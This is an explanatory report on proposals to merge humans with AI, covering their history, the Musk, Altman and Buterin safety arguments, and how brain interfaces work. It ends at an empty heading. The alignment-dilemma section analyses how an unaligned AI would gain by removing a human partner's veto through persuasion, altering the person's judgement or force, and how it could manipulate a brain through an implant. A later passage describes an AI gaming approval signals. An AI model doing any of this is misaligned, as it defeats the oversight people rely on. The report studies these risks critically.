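# Merging humans with AI and leaving biological reproduction behind: the transhumanist arguments and their risks

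## What merging with AI means and where the idea comes from

Transhumanism is the view that humans should use technology to go beyond their biological limits. Some transhumanists, and some technologists who do not call themselves transhumanists, propose that people join their minds to artificial systems to keep up with AI. The proposals range from brain implants to computer copies of whole brains, and some proponents expect that new minds would then be copied and designed instead of born. "Merging" can refer to any of these proposals, so people who argue about it may have different procedures in mind.

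Some paralysed people can already move a cursor across a screen without using their hands. Electrodes pick up activity in the brain, and software works out which movement the person intends. *AI as IA* (Erler and Müller, 2025) reports that people have controlled tablets, wheelchairs, speech synthesizers and robotic limbs in much the same way. Someone using such a system has merged with a machine to a degree in action, since they can move the cursor just by intending to, but hardly at all in thought. The software does not decide where the cursor should go, and if someone unplugs it, the person loses a way of acting but keeps every belief, memory and wish.

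Merging means any lasting union of a human mind with an artificial system in which the two think or act as one. The joint system of a living human brain and an AI is called a hybrid. The cursor user meets the definition of merging only because user and machine act as one. Most hopes and fears about merging concern machines that would also take part in the thinking.

### The basic terms

A brain-computer interface is a device that reads signals from the brain, writes signals into it, or both. Some need surgery, and others, such as headsets that measure electrical activity through the scalp, do not. An upload, or whole brain emulation, is a working computer copy of a particular person's brain. Alignment is the problem of making an AI pursue what its makers or users intend.

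In this report, superintelligence means an AI that far exceeds humans in nearly all cognitive work. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 definition, which Erler and Müller quote, is broader and covers any intellect that greatly outperforms humans in virtually all domains, however it is built and whether or not it is conscious. A sufficiently enhanced human would therefore qualify. Using the word only for AI leaves open whether a merged person could ever match a superintelligent AI.

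A posthuman is a being descended from or made by humans whose capacities lie far outside the present human range. Bostrom (2008), in *Why I Want to be a Posthuman When I Grow Up*, defines the word more exactly, as a being with at least one "general central capacity" far above the maximum that any current human can reach without new technology. He lists three such capacities: healthspan (staying healthy and active), cognition and emotion. He warns that other authors use the word in very different senses. By his definition, becoming posthuman and merging with AI are distinct, and either can happen without the other. Someone whom a drug kept vigorous to the age of 170 would be posthuman without any machine. A person who moves a cursor through a brain implant has an interface in the brain but isn't posthuman, unless moving a cursor by thought counts as a capacity far above the human maximum.

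### Five grades of merging

The proposals fall into five grades, which differ in what stays biological, what the person loses if someone switches the machine off, and whether new people are still born.

| Grade | What stays biological | What switching off costs | How new people come about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant use of an AI assistant | The whole brain and body | The help, and any skill the person has let lapse | Birth |
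| Implant that reads and writes | The whole brain and body, with electrodes added | Whatever the implant let the person do, sense or recall | Birth |
| Gradual replacement of the brain | A shrinking part of the brain, perhaps all of the body | The functions of the artificial parts, in the end life itself | Birth, while the body remains |
| Upload | Nothing | The running mind, though a stored copy could restart it | Copying |
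| Artificial descendants | Nothing | The descendant's own mind, and no human's | Design |

A person can consult an AI assistant all day about what to write, whom to answer and what to decide, without any surgery. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (Tong, 2026) traces two ways of picturing this relationship between person and computer to the early 1960s. The psychologist J. C. R. Licklider imagined the computer as a colleague, and the engineer Douglas Engelbart imagined it as part of a system of tools under human control. Unlike a tool, a colleague may propose goals. Tong also lists gradual loss of skill among the ways such partnerships fail. A person who loses skills this way and then gives up the assistant may be less able than before they started using it.

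An implant that both reads and writes brain activity can bypass the senses and the muscles. Controlling a cursor requires only reading. Writing, usually by electrical stimulation, changes brain activity directly. This is a larger step than it may seem, because stimulation could change what a person feels or attends to before they make any judgement, whereas advice from an AI assistant arrives as words they can doubt before acting. Erler and Müller mention that military planners have considered damping pain and fear in soldiers, which would require an interface that writes.

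In gradual replacement, surgeons would exchange parts of a person's brain for artificial ones, step by step, while the person goes on living. A power failure would resemble a small stroke early in the process and would kill the person near the end. Nobody can say which operation turns the machine from something the person has into most of what the person is. The rest of the body may be untouched throughout, so the person could still conceive children in the ordinary way.

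Replacement can also end in an upload. *Uploading by the Moravec Procedure* describes a method, proposed by the roboticist Hans Moravec, in which a robot surgeon works on the exposed brain of an awake patient. The robot monitors the cells it can reach, sets up a computer simulation that reproduces their activity, and then removes them. It repeats these steps until the skull is empty and the simulation is running. Whether the patient survives is disputed. Anyone who can run the upload can also reproduce it by running a second copy, which begins with all the memories of the first.

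Artificial descendants inherit from humans only what designers put into them. Strictly, they fall outside the definition of merging, because no living human mind is joined with AI. They belong on the list because some of the same writers treat them as a continuation of the human line. In *Moravec's Mind Age*, the reviewer Tom Easton (1997) reports that Moravec regarded robots as the children of human minds. People who accept that description may see no great loss if uploads and designed minds eventually replace everyone else, while those who reject it will see that future as human extinction.

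### Hard cases

A smartphone is mostly a tool, even though its owner has it at hand all day and many owners feel its loss keenly. Erler and Müller use the example of a calculator to separate tools from enhancements. It gives someone the right product without improving their arithmetic, because it does the arithmetic for them. Looking up a route on a phone is similar. The phone would be more than a tool if an assistant on it kept track of the owner's commitments, drafted their replies and weighed their options all day, so that no one, including the owner, could tell which of the two had done the thinking. That would be merging by constant use, in its weakest form. Some philosophers would draw the line much earlier and count even a notebook as part of its owner's mind.

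To fit a cochlear implant, surgeons place electrodes in the inner ear, and a processor turns sound into pulses that stimulate the auditory nerve. The implant is permanent and sits inside the head, and the user hears through it without having to think about it. It meets the definition of merging with a machine, as an interface that sends signals to the nervous system but does not read them. But it draws no conclusions and pursues no goals, so it raises few of the questions about merging with AI. A processor that selected which voices its user should hear would raise more of them, even with the electrodes in the same place. The depth of a device in the body is therefore a poor guide to how much it shares in the user's thinking.

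A close friendship with a chatbot is not merging, because the person and the chatbot remain separate, though it may change the person's opinions more than any implant has. Licklider (1960) explained the title of *Man-Computer Symbiosis* with the example of the fig tree and the wasp that pollinates it. The wasp's larva feeds inside the fig and the tree cannot reproduce without the wasp, but they remain two organisms. A user may depend on a chatbot just as heavily and still be able to disagree with it. The friendship would become merging only if the user stopped forming judgements independently of the chatbot.

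### Changing birth and ending it

Artificial wombs and lab-made eggs and sperm often come up in discussions of copying minds, but using them would still be biological reproduction. An artificial womb would carry a fetus outside anyone's body. Eggs and sperm grown from ordinary body cells would let people have genetic children when they otherwise couldn't. Either technology would change who can become a parent and what they go through to become one. In both cases, human cells would still divide, an embryo would form, and a child with a human genome would spend years growing up.

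Postbiological reproduction means making new minds by copying, combining or designing software, without an embryo or birth. These minds need not have a childhood. A copy of an uploaded adult would start as an adult with the original's memories, while a designed mind might start without any person's memories. A child takes nine months to develop before birth and most of two decades to grow up, but copying a mind would take only as long as transferring the data, and further copies would be no harder to make. A society that used artificial wombs for every pregnancy could still be entirely human, but if it reproduced only by copying, biological humans would die out as the last generation aged.

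*The World, the Flesh & the Devil*, published by the British crystallographer J. D. Bernal in 1929, combined the ideas of merging with machines and leaving biological reproduction behind. Bernal imagined a human life that begins in an "ectogenetic factory", an industrial-scale artificial womb, an idea he took from the geneticist J. B. S. Haldane. The person then lives an ordinary life for sixty to a hundred and twenty years, with time for dancing, poetry and love. After that, surgeons move the brain into a short cylinder, where an artificial circulation feeds it and its nerves connect to instruments and machines. Eventually the direct human line dwindles, and a new kind of life with none of the old substance carries on.

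### From Bernal to Kurzweil

Bernal's chapter already contains most of the later proposals. He reasoned that once surgeons could connect a nerve to an electrical device, they could connect one brain to another, and that permanent links would produce "compound" minds whose members share memories and outlive any one brain. He also thought that replacing an organic brain cell with a synthetic one would not break the continuity of consciousness, which is the idea behind gradual replacement. His account lacks the threat of machines overtaking humans. In it, people give up their bodies because bodies wear out, and because limbs use nine-tenths of the energy in a worker's food while the brain does the important work.

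Bernal recognized the obvious objection that good instruments outside an unaltered body might give people all the control they need. Healthy people considering an implant today face the same objection. Bernal conceded that the first transformed people might well perform worse than healthy ones, but argued that someone whose body had failed would "still be better off than a dead man". He expected the advantage to come later, when human physiology had become the limit on what people could do. He gave his scheme, or something like it, about an even chance of occurring.

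Historians have often misdated the word "transhumanism". Dunér (2025), in *Julian Huxley, Evolutionism and the History of Transhumanism*, found that the British biologist Julian Huxley worked out the term in a private note of 11 February 1951, after coming across the word "transhuman" in T. S. Eliot's play *The Cocktail Party*. He used it publicly in lectures in Washington that April and reached a wide readership with an essay in 1957. The common date of 1927 probably comes from an older book of his, which he reissued in revised form in 1957. The French engineer Jean Coutrot had already used the word in 1937, and the Canadian writer W. D. Lighthall had used it in 1940.

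In *Transhumanism* (a 2015 reprint of the 1957 essay), Huxley wanted better education, more beautiful towns, techniques of spiritual development and a policy to limit population growth. The absence of implants and thinking machines would surprise a reader who knew only the present debate. Huxley described his goal as "man remaining man, but transcending himself". This idea drew on his long commitment to eugenics, which he had expected in 1936 to become part of the religion of the future, as Dunér documents. The movement now called transhumanism took shape from the 1970s and rarely discusses Huxley at length. Bostrom (2014), in *Introduction—The transhumanist FAQ*, defines it by its interest in technologies that would eliminate ageing and greatly enhance human intellectual, physical and psychological capacities. An upload fits that definition, but it is much less clear whether it would be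 "man remaining man".

Two papers from 1960 added computers and control engineering to the idea. Licklider, who wrote one of them, had logged his own working hours in 1957 and found that about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think: finding data, converting units and plotting graphs, all of which a machine could do. He hoped that brains and computers would soon be "coupled together very tightly", with humans setting the goals, "at least in the early years". His paper is one of the founding texts on human-computer partnership, but it presents the partnership as temporary. An Air Force study group had estimated that machines alone would do little thinking of military significance before 1980, which left perhaps five years to develop the partnership and fifteen to use it. Licklider added that the fifteen might be ten or five hundred. After that, he was ready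 to concede most thinking to the machines.

Manfred Clynes and Nathan Kline coined "cyborg" in the same year for something much narrower than the word now suggests. In *Cyborgs and Space* (1960), they wanted to adapt astronauts' bodies to space instead of having them carry an earthly environment with them. Their working example was a small pump that researchers had implanted under the skin of rats to release a drug slowly. Joined to a sensor, such a pump could regulate blood pressure or protect against radiation without the astronaut's attention. The machine would regulate the body so that the human stayed free to think and feel, which is nearly the opposite of sharing thought with a machine. They also proposed that someone on earth should be able to trigger a dose remotely, because a psychotic astronaut might refuse medication.

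Moravec, who worked at Carnegie Mellon University, combined Bernal's surgery with Licklider's expectation about machines. By Easton's account, his 1988 book *Mind Children* forecast that people could transfer their minds into computers within about fifty years, or by the late 2030s. In *After Life*, an article adapted from the book, Moravec (1989) explains why he thought of machines as heirs. On his account, genes hold about a billion bits that evolution found by blind trial over some three billion years. Learning is a faster kind of evolution that stores its results in the connections between nerve cells. If what matters about people lies more in that learned information than in their genes, then a machine that received it would be an heir of sorts. Moravec called the future he expected "postbiological or even supernatural" (quoted in Rasmus's review of the book).

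The American inventor Ray Kurzweil gave the idea its best-known dates. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he forecast that machines would reach human-level intelligence by 2029 and that the "singularity", a profound and disruptive transformation of human capability, would come in 2045. In *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), he kept both dates and expected that in the 2030s microscopic robots would begin to link the outer layer of the brain to computers outside the body. He expects people to become part of the new intelligence rather than compete with it. Elon Musk, whose company Neuralink makes brain implants, and Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, have since argued more defensively that AI may make people who do not merge with it obsolete.

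## The argument that merging would protect humanity from AI

Musk and Altman think that AI will overtake people whether or not anyone wants it to, and that people who join with it will be safer than people who stand apart from it. Vitalik Buterin, who created the Ethereum blockchain, reached a similar conclusion by a different route. Their arguments share five steps:

1. Someone will build a superintelligence.
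2. A superintelligence that is separate from humans will endanger them, either by turning on them or by leaving them with no influence.
3. An AI that people have joined closely enough is not separate from them.
4. People can join with AI this closely before a separate superintelligence arrives.
5. So people should join with AI, and soon.

### Three versions of the argument

Musk explained his version in 2017 to the writer Tim Urban, who published their conversations in Wait But Why's *Neuralink and the Brain's Magical Future*. Musk feared that a small group might monopolize AI, or that the AI might go rogue. His remedy addresses how slowly people communicate with machines. He argued that someone typing on a phone with two thumbs puts out so little information that a much faster AI would "go by itself" instead of waiting. The slower the communication, he said, the more the AI remains "other"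 and the more likely it is to turn on people.

Elon Musk expects a fast implant that reads from and writes to the brain to make AI a further layer of it, on top of the limbic system, which handles emotions and drives, and the cortex, which does most of the reasoning. People say "I'm hungry", not "my limbic system is hungry", and he thinks they would likewise come to regard the AI's answers as their own. If everyone who wanted such an extension had one, billions of human-AI pairs would "collectively, make decisions about the future". Without merging, he thought people would be left behind like house cats, which he called a good outcome. In an interview for Axios' *Elon Musk*, he made a harsher comparison, to the apes that humans have pushed into small habitats and zoos. In the same interview he called merging a "democratization of intelligence", because governments and large corporations would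 no longer be the only ones with the most powerful minds.

Altman, in *The Merge*, also from 2017, argued that two species will clash if both want to be dominant, because only one can be. He therefore wanted "one team where all members care about the well-being of everyone else". Without a successful merge, he thought, humans might be the "biological bootloader for digital intelligence". A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main system. He had no fixed method in mind, and counted both electrodes in the brain and everyone becoming close friends with a chatbot, though the latter is not merging in the sense used here.

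In *My techno-optimism*, Buterin (2023) arrived at merging after rejecting two alternatives. The first was to give one international body a monopoly on the most advanced AI. He objected that such a body could become a small world government, and that people don't seem to trust any particular institution with that much power. The second was "polytheistic AI", in which many companies and individuals develop many AIs so that none grows far stronger than the rest. His experience with Ethereum made him doubt that such a balance would last. The share of the network that relied on one dominant program had fallen from over 70 per cent to under 45, but only because people worked to reduce it. He argued that once AIs were more powerful than humans, no outside force could restore a lost balance, and that even a stable balance might leave humans as pets.

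Buterin's alternative begins with ordinary tools. An artist and an AI could revise a picture together, instead of the AI finishing it from a single instruction. Developers could split an AI system into parts that plan, act and interpret the world, with people giving feedback between the parts. But he didn't expect people using tools by hand to keep up with an AI that thinks a thousand times faster. He therefore proposed moving to brain-computer interfaces, which he thought could shorten the loop between person and machine from seconds to milliseconds, and eventually to mind uploading. Involving people at each step of a decision would reduce the temptation to hand high-level planning to the AI, which would make the AI less likely to do something nobody wanted.

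### What the proponents say now

Musk changed his mind about building superintelligence but not about merging with it. In 2015 he told Urban that "we shouldn't build it". By 2017 he had concluded that his warnings were having no effect and that he should help develop AI in a good way. Olson (2026), in *Boosting Your Brain With a Chip Carries a Price*, reports that in January 2026 Musk was still presenting Neuralink's implants as a way for humans to keep pace with superintelligent AI, and said he would increase production that year.

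Altman later co-founded a brain-interface company, Merge Labs. Bloomberg's *Altman’s Merge Raises $252 Million to Link Brains and Computers* (2026) says the company aims to connect people and AI to "maximize human ability, agency, and experience". The Decoder's *OpenAI invests in Merge Labs* reports that OpenAI, an investor in the company, describes such interfaces as a more natural way to interact with AI. Both are reasons to want a better product, whether or not AI is dangerous. In 2024, the Hyperdimensional newsletter's *Humanity's Next Leap* had already observed that Altman and other leading figures in AI rarely talked about the merge any more, and guessed that Altman might consider it too much for the public.

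In 2024, Buterin told the career advice organization 80,000 Hours that he put the chance of a catastrophe from AI, such as extinction, at 8 or 9 per cent, slightly lower than the year before. His interviewer, Rob Wiblin, said he suspected that merging was a vain hope. *Vitalik Buterin on Human Agency in the AI Era* (Buterin, Dew and Pande, 2026) discusses the more immediate risks of relying too much on automated systems and the growing importance of thinking for oneself. Buterin raised the same concern for human agency in his 2023 essay, but people can act on the 2026 warning without an implant.

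The entrepreneur D. Scott Phoenix, a newer advocate of merging, argues from evolutionary biology. In his 2026 TED talk, *Why humans should merge with AI*, he urged people to "eat the AI". According to Recall's *Why Humans Should Merge with AI* (2026), a machine-made summary of the talk, he compared merging with the ancient union of cells that produced mitochondria, the parts of a cell that supply its energy, and warned that an AI that stays separate will replace people. But the bacterium that became the mitochondrion lost most of its genes and can no longer live on its own, so how reassuring the analogy is depends largely on whether humans would be the host or the bacterium.

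Phoenix also told the audience that "the advantages of integration will be hard to compete with", according to a news article excerpted by the Center for Genetics and Society (2026). He expected people to hold out for a while, as they did with smartphones, and then give in. He was predicting that people will merge under competitive pressure, which is no reason to think they will be safer afterwards.

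### Whether superintelligence is inevitable

Altman reasoned in 2017 that scientific advances eventually happen unless the laws of physics prevent them. Even if he is right, "eventually" could mean ten years or three hundred, and the case for merging now depends on which. Buterin gave a more practical reason, that he thought only a world government could find and stop every small group working on AI with its own laptops and graphics chips. Hyperdimensional similarly argued that strict limits would commit governments to using force anywhere in the world to control software, which anyone can copy at no cost.

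Companies build the most capable systems with far more resources than a small group with laptops would have. Buterin himself said in 2024 that people had come to see training an AI as something to spend a billion dollars on. Projects of that size are hard to hide, and few organizations can afford them. Better algorithms might eventually let a small group build a superintelligence, but the first one would probably come from a company that governments already knew about.

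By 2026, heads of leading AI companies were calling for a slower pace. In September, Dario Amodei, head of OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, published an essay titled *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and the news agency ANI reported that Altman agreed with him. The Associated Press reported the same month that OpenAI had paused training of its latest models after its agents probed government websites, and that President Trump had vowed never to "stifle" AI. So companies can pause training when they are worried enough, but a lasting halt would need the agreement of governments and rivals that have not given it.

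Public opinion may be less of an obstacle to delaying AI than Altman and Musk assumed. Buterin ran nine small Twitter polls, with different wordings and audiences, asking whether people would prefer a single body to monopolize advanced AI with a ten-year head start or everyone to wait ten years. A majority chose the delay in all nine polls, and by at least two to one in seven. His followers don't represent the general public, and the polls didn't offer the option of carrying on as now. But the results suggest that people who dislike a monopoly on AI may accept a general delay.

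Timing is a further difficulty for advocates of merging. Musk told Urban that he did not want superintelligence to get too far ahead of a merged brain-computer interface. He estimated then that people without disabilities could use such devices in eight to ten years, or between 2025 and 2027, depending on regulators and on how well the devices worked for people with disabilities. The technologist Ramez Naam told Urban that it might be fifty years before people began to get implants for reasons other than disability, and longer before most people did.

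The argument is most persuasive if AI is too hard to stop but develops slowly enough for billions of people to get implants first. Implants will come too late to protect most people if Naam is closer to the truth and nobody can slow AI down. And if governments can hold AI back for decades while implants catch up, they could also use that time to make AI safe by other means.

### Whether separateness or goals make AI dangerous

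Musk treats separateness as a cause of hostility, but many separate beings get along. A guide dog is much faster than its owner and has a better sense of smell, yet it doesn't turn on the owner. Closely joined things can also harm each other. A cancer cell is part of the body it kills, with the same blood supply and nearly the same genes.

The danger that Musk and Altman describe comes from an AI's goals. Musk asked Urban how anyone could ensure that separate and vastly more intelligent AIs don't have "optimization functions", or goals, that conflict with human interests. Altman predicted conflict where two species want the same thing and only one can have it. An AI that didn't want dominance wouldn't fight people for it. Many different goals might lead an AI to seek power, since power helps with almost anything, but the problem would still be the AI's goals. Altman's remedy is a team whose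 members care about one another, but an AI with good goals could care about people without merging with them.

Step 3 of the argument therefore depends on whether a close connection would change an AI's goals. It might if people connected to the AI during training, when it acquires its goals. Connecting an already trained AI to a brain would let it exchange information with a person faster, but speed alone would not make the AI care about what the person wants.

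Musk's comparison with the layers of the brain suggests that an AI could serve a less intelligent person, as the cortex serves the hungers and fears of the far less intelligent limbic system. niplav, in *Brain-Computer Interfaces and AI Alignment*, calls the comparison leaky, because the two parts of the brain are not a more and a less intelligent agent with different goals. They also grew from the same embryo, and neither can outlive the other. Urban describes Musk's AI layer as a customized system in the cloud, so it would run on computers elsewhere and could keep running after the person died. This would be true even if the person felt that the AI was part of them. Urban reported that he understood for one evening how the AI could be him, but had lost the idea by the next day.

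### Whether billions of merged people would check one another

Musk also argues that distributing AI's power among many people would protect humanity. "If everyone's from planet Krypton, that's great", he told Urban, but a single Superman with the personality of Hitler would be a problem. Urban took this to mean that many augmented people would hold one another in check, and that humans would be less likely to lose control of AI if it were spread so widely and had such varied goals. Hyperdimensional supports part of this by citing Alexis de Tocqueville, the nineteenth-century French writer on democracy, who observed that when everyone can hope to reach the top, each person meets so many equals that each is individually weak.

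Having an AI as good as an opponent's could plausibly protect people in contests. A lawyer with a brilliant AI gains little if the opposing lawyer has one too. Protection against destruction is less plausible, because people who own an equally good AI can still die from a new virus. Nielsen (2024), in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, describes the general problem that a deeper understanding of the world gives people ever more power both to improve it and to damage it.

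Suppose a billion people had merged with AI, and in any given year each had a one-in-a-billion chance of trying to cause mass death with the means to succeed. The chance of at least one such attempt in a year would be about 63 per cent, and the others would have to stop it every time. Musk described one cheap form of attack to Axios, a swarm of assassin drones built from face-recognition chips, small explosive charges and standard drones, for which "no new technology is needed". People would not be much safer from such a swarm if everyone could build one.

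Checks and balances also work by threatening retaliation, which requires knowing who attacked. Buterin pointed out that someone could release an artificial plague and no one could tell who had made it, and that laboratories would already synthesize and ship a genetic sequence within five days. With manipulation, an attacker can easily measure whether a message has changed someone's vote, but a defender first has to decide which kinds of persuasion are illegitimate.

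Differences in power would matter as well. Buterin explained to 80,000 Hours that if every AI grows exponentially at the same rate, the ratios between them stay the same, but if growth is faster than exponential, a small lead widens. A simple model shows how much. Let each AI's rate of growth be proportional to the square of its capability, so that

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = x^2, \qquad x(t) = \frac{x_0}{1 - x_0 t}.$$

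If one AI starts with a strength of 1.0 and another with 1.1, then by time 0.9 the first has reached 10 and the second 110, so a 10 per cent lead has become elevenfold. Nobody knows whether AI would grow like this. If it did, distributing AI equally at the start would not keep it equal, and one person's AI might soon be stronger than everyone else's combined.

A world of powerful individuals could still be fairly safe if it had enough technologies that favour defenders, such as cleaner indoor air, faster vaccines and more secure computers. Buterin's essay is mainly a case for building them. These technologies would protect people whether or not they had merged with AI. Without them, giving billions of people greater powers could make the world more dangerous, even if every AI did exactly what its user wanted.

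### The alignment dilemma

The most serious objection to merging for safety is that joining an unaligned AI exposes the person to it, while people are already safe from an aligned AI without joining it. niplav makes both points and adds that using a brain interface to align an already aligned AI is trivial.

The first risk is that an unaligned AI would gain direct access to a brain. People have some resistance to manipulation by speech because their ancestors long lived among others who tried to manipulate them, but they did not evolve protection against signals that an intelligent adversary writes directly to their neurons. An AI confined to a computer could also use a connected person to act in the outside world. Restricting the implant to a few brain regions would make it less useful and might not reduce the danger much, because brain regions are not fully isolated from one another. In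 niplav's view, an interface that only reads from the brain would avoid this risk, although the AI could still learn more quickly how people think.

Altman unintentionally gave a mild example. He cited phones and social media feeds as evidence that the merge had begun, and in the same passage wrote that he had found their algorithms very hard to resist and had become badly addicted to the internet. The feeds optimized for what their creators chose and gained more power over him as they took up more of his day, although he could still put the phone down.

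The second risk comes from the veto. Suppose that a human partner can sometimes block the AI's plans. Let the AI's preferred plan be worth V by the AI's own goals, let the plan that the human would allow be worth W, and let p be the probability that the human blocks the preferred plan. With the human in place, the AI can expect

$$(1 - p)V + pW.$$

Suppose the AI values its own plan at V and the plan the human would permit at W, and the human blocks the AI's plan with probability p. By removing the human's veto, the AI gains p(V − W), minus whatever it loses by doing so. The value of p(V − W) is zero if the human never blocks anything, in which case the veto protects nobody, or if the AI values the permitted plan as highly as its own, in which case the veto is unnecessary. So whenever the veto would protect people, the AI has something to gain by removing it. For this reason, niplav expects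 an unaligned AI to remove the human from the partnership by persuasion, by altering the person's judgement or by force.

This conclusion assumes, as niplav states, that the AI is a maximizer, a system that always chooses whatever best achieves its goals. An AI with weaker or more limited drives might leave the veto in place. Engineers might also try to make the human hard to remove. niplav considers having a human do the AI's long-term planning, which may be the part most likely to produce dangerous plans, and leaving only short-term planning to the machine. Such an AI could not easily discard its partner, but it would plan no faster than the partner could, so developers would be tempted to build a faster one without a human.

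Alignment can also come in degrees, which weakens the dilemma. An AI might have roughly good goals and accept correction, but still misunderstand what people want in ways that a person would notice. The human feedback that Buterin proposes at every step could then prevent real disasters. But developers would have to make the AI accept that feedback before anyone connected it to a brain. A person could also supervise such an AI from a keyboard.

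Even if the AI were fully aligned, people might still want to merge with it for reasons other than safety. A benevolent superintelligence could keep everyone healthy and entertained while making every important decision itself. Musk compares that life to a house cat's, and Buterin compares it to a pet's. Some people would rather have an implant than live that way, because they would want to keep some influence over human affairs. Whether an implant would give them that influence is a separate question from whether it would keep them safe.

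### Merging as faster interaction

niplav looked for a published explanation of how merging would make AI safe and found none that was clear, which seemed worrying given that Musk had founded a company on the idea. Most proposals, on inspection, amount to letting a person do faster what they can already do with a keyboard. They can rate an AI's answers, inspect its internal workings or override its choices. If none of these makes an AI safe at ordinary speed, doing them more quickly is unlikely to.

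A supervisor who reads and reacts faster will catch more mistakes, but the benefit is a fixed multiple, while AI keeps improving. In niplav's example, an interface that makes supervisors twice as effective loses its advantage once the AI becomes twice as capable. If AI systems doubled in speed every year, making a supervisor ten times faster would offset a little over three years of progress, and making one a hundred times faster would offset between six and seven years.

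Urban raised a version of this worry with Musk, pointing out that a computer would still think far faster than a person with an implant. Musk replied that raising bandwidth by orders of magnitude would not solve every problem but was "directionally correct", and asked why anyone would go in any other direction. A few years could be valuable if researchers used them well. But Musk's answer assumes that a wider channel to the AI can only help. It probably would help if the AI were aligned or correctable, but it would also give an unaligned AI more access to the person.

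### Using brain interfaces without merging

The philosopher Robert Long, whose analysis niplav summarizes, distinguished three ways brain-computer interfaces could help with alignment: enhancing human abilities, merging people with AI, and providing data from which an AI could learn human values. The dilemma is an argument against merging, but it mostly does not apply to enhancement or data collection, because neither requires anyone to merge with an AI that may be unaligned.

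An AI could learn values from a brain during its training. In the simplest arrangement, the AI would present possible outcomes, an interface would read how desirable the person found each one, and the AI would learn to pursue those the person rated highest. Brain activity might reveal hesitation or disgust that a person doesn't put into words. But an AI that developers reward for a signal of approval could learn to produce the signal instead of the outcome, and a device that could write to the brain would make this easier. niplav also doubts that the brain stores its ultimate values separately from its habits and its ideas about how to get things, in a form that an AI could use. Still, brain data could improve an AI's goals while developers are forming them, whereas connecting a finished AI to a brain would not. Collecting the data would only require a few volunteers to wear a read-only device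 for the length of a study.

Enhancement would be for the people who work on alignment. A researcher with an implant might look up facts in the middle of a conversation, hold eleven items in mind instead of seven, or send a colleague a complicated mental model instead of spending an afternoon explaining it. niplav suggests comparing the possible gain with the effect of writing or the internet on human thought. Better access to living brains could also speed up neuroscience and so bring uploading closer. Uploaded researchers who ran faster than biological ones could do years of alignment work in a few months, and they would share most human values from the start.

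The people trying to make AI more powerful would want the same implants. Unless alignment researchers got them first or benefited more from them, enhancement would speed up both sides and leave the balance roughly where it was. Olson reports, for example, that Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's effort to build superintelligence, wants to put off having children until Neuralink or something like it can augment their intelligence. Those children would take about twenty years to grow up, and Musk told Urban that this delay was why he preferred implants to genetics.

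Making people more intelligent may not solve the problem either. If building unaligned AI is reckless, many very intelligent people are already being reckless, and more intelligence would help only if it made them see the danger. niplav thinks it might, if they just haven't had time to work through the arguments. If they lack something more like wisdom, a better memory won't provide it. People with implants that made them vastly more intelligent than everyone else could also be dangerous themselves, for example if they developed a taste for power.

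Money and talent spent on implants also can't go to other alignment work. niplav ranks brain interfaces below interpretability, the study of what happens inside an AI as it computes, which needs no surgery and would probably help with many kinds of AI. Collecting the arguments still raised niplav's estimate of brain interfaces' value for alignment by a factor of about one and a half.

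## What brain interfaces can do and how much they carry

Musk's case for merging rests on the hope that an implant would raise the bandwidth between people and machines, meaning the amount of information that passes between them per second. Surgeons first put a long-term implant of this kind into a person in June 2004. Nature (2022) recounts how the recipient, a man paralysed in a stabbing, learned to move a cursor and control a television. Enough people have used such devices since then to give a fair idea of how fast they are.

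### From a firing neuron to a cursor or a word

Neurons signal with spikes, electrical pulses that last about a thousandth of a second. An electrode has to sit within roughly a tenth of a millimetre of a neuron to pick up its spikes clearly. The implant amplifies the voltage at each electrode, filters out slow drifts and counts a spike whenever the voltage crosses a threshold well above the background noise. It updates the spike count for each electrode many times a second.

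A program called a decoder turns those counts into movement. It can do this because neurons in the motor cortex, the part of the brain that controls the muscles, fire at different rates depending on which way a person means to move. A simple and widely used description is

$$f = b + m\cos(\theta - \theta_0),$$

where f is the neuron's firing rate, θ is the intended direction, θ₀ is the direction the neuron prefers, b is its average rate and m is how strongly direction affects it. Suppose a neuron prefers rightward movement, averages 20 spikes a second and has an m of 10. It fires 30 times a second when the person means to go right and 10 times when they mean to go left. For both up and down it fires 20 times, so this neuron alone can't distinguish them, but a second neuron that prefers upward movement can. Real neurons are also noisy, which is why decoders combine dozens or hundreds of them.

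To train the decoder, the user watches a cursor move and tries to move a hand along with it. The software compares the spike counts with the intended movement to calculate how much weight to give each electrode. It then uses those weights to convert new counts into cursor speed. The user can see the cursor drift and steer it back, so even a mediocre decoder can be quite usable.

Decoding speech requires electrodes in the brain areas that control the lips, tongue and larynx. The person tries to talk, and a neural network estimates which of the roughly forty sounds of English they are attempting. A language model then picks the most likely words for those sounds, and a screen displays them or a synthetic voice speaks them. The language model greatly reduces errors but may replace an unusual word with a more likely one. Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, points to the harder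 problem of separating what someone is trying to say from what they are reading silently, imagining or holding back. As decoders improve, they can pick up more of the person's unspoken language, so the person has to confirm which of it they want to send.

### Why writing is cruder than reading

A device writes to the brain by passing pulses of current through an electrode, which makes nearby neurons fire. The current activates many kinds of neurons at once, along with nerve fibres that pass the electrode on their way elsewhere. Normally, neighbouring neurons do different jobs and fire at different times. No existing implant can reproduce that pattern across a large population of cells, and nobody knows which pattern would represent a given face or sentence in a given person's brain.

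Software can learn to interpret the signals a device reads from the brain, but when a device writes signals to the brain, the brain has to do most of the learning. This works well with cochlear implants, where about twenty electrodes are enough for many users to follow speech, partly because auditory nerve fibres are arranged by pitch. Deep brain stimulation, which eases the tremor of Parkinson's disease, also works well, but it sends steady pulses that carry no message.

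Vision has been much harder. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, the neuroscientists Zheng and Meister (2024) describe implants that stimulated blind people's retinas with signals from a video camera. After decades of work, all the recipients were still legally blind, and the main companies had closed. Stimulating the visual system typically produces phosphenes, small flashes of light, and a hundred of them make a very poor picture. Zheng and Meister suggest having a computer describe the scene aloud instead, which a device could already do in 2018.

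Some enthusiasts hope that implants will one day install skills directly. Jiang objects that a skill like playing the piano doesn't exist in the brain alone. It also depends on the player's hands, muscle control and sense of touch, and on years of correcting mistakes with that particular body. A pattern copied from one pianist's cortex would not fit another person's fingers. Stimulation might still speed up practice, and Jiang leaves open whether a device could write purely factual knowledge into the brain, since such knowledge depends less on the body.

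### What trials have shown and what companies report

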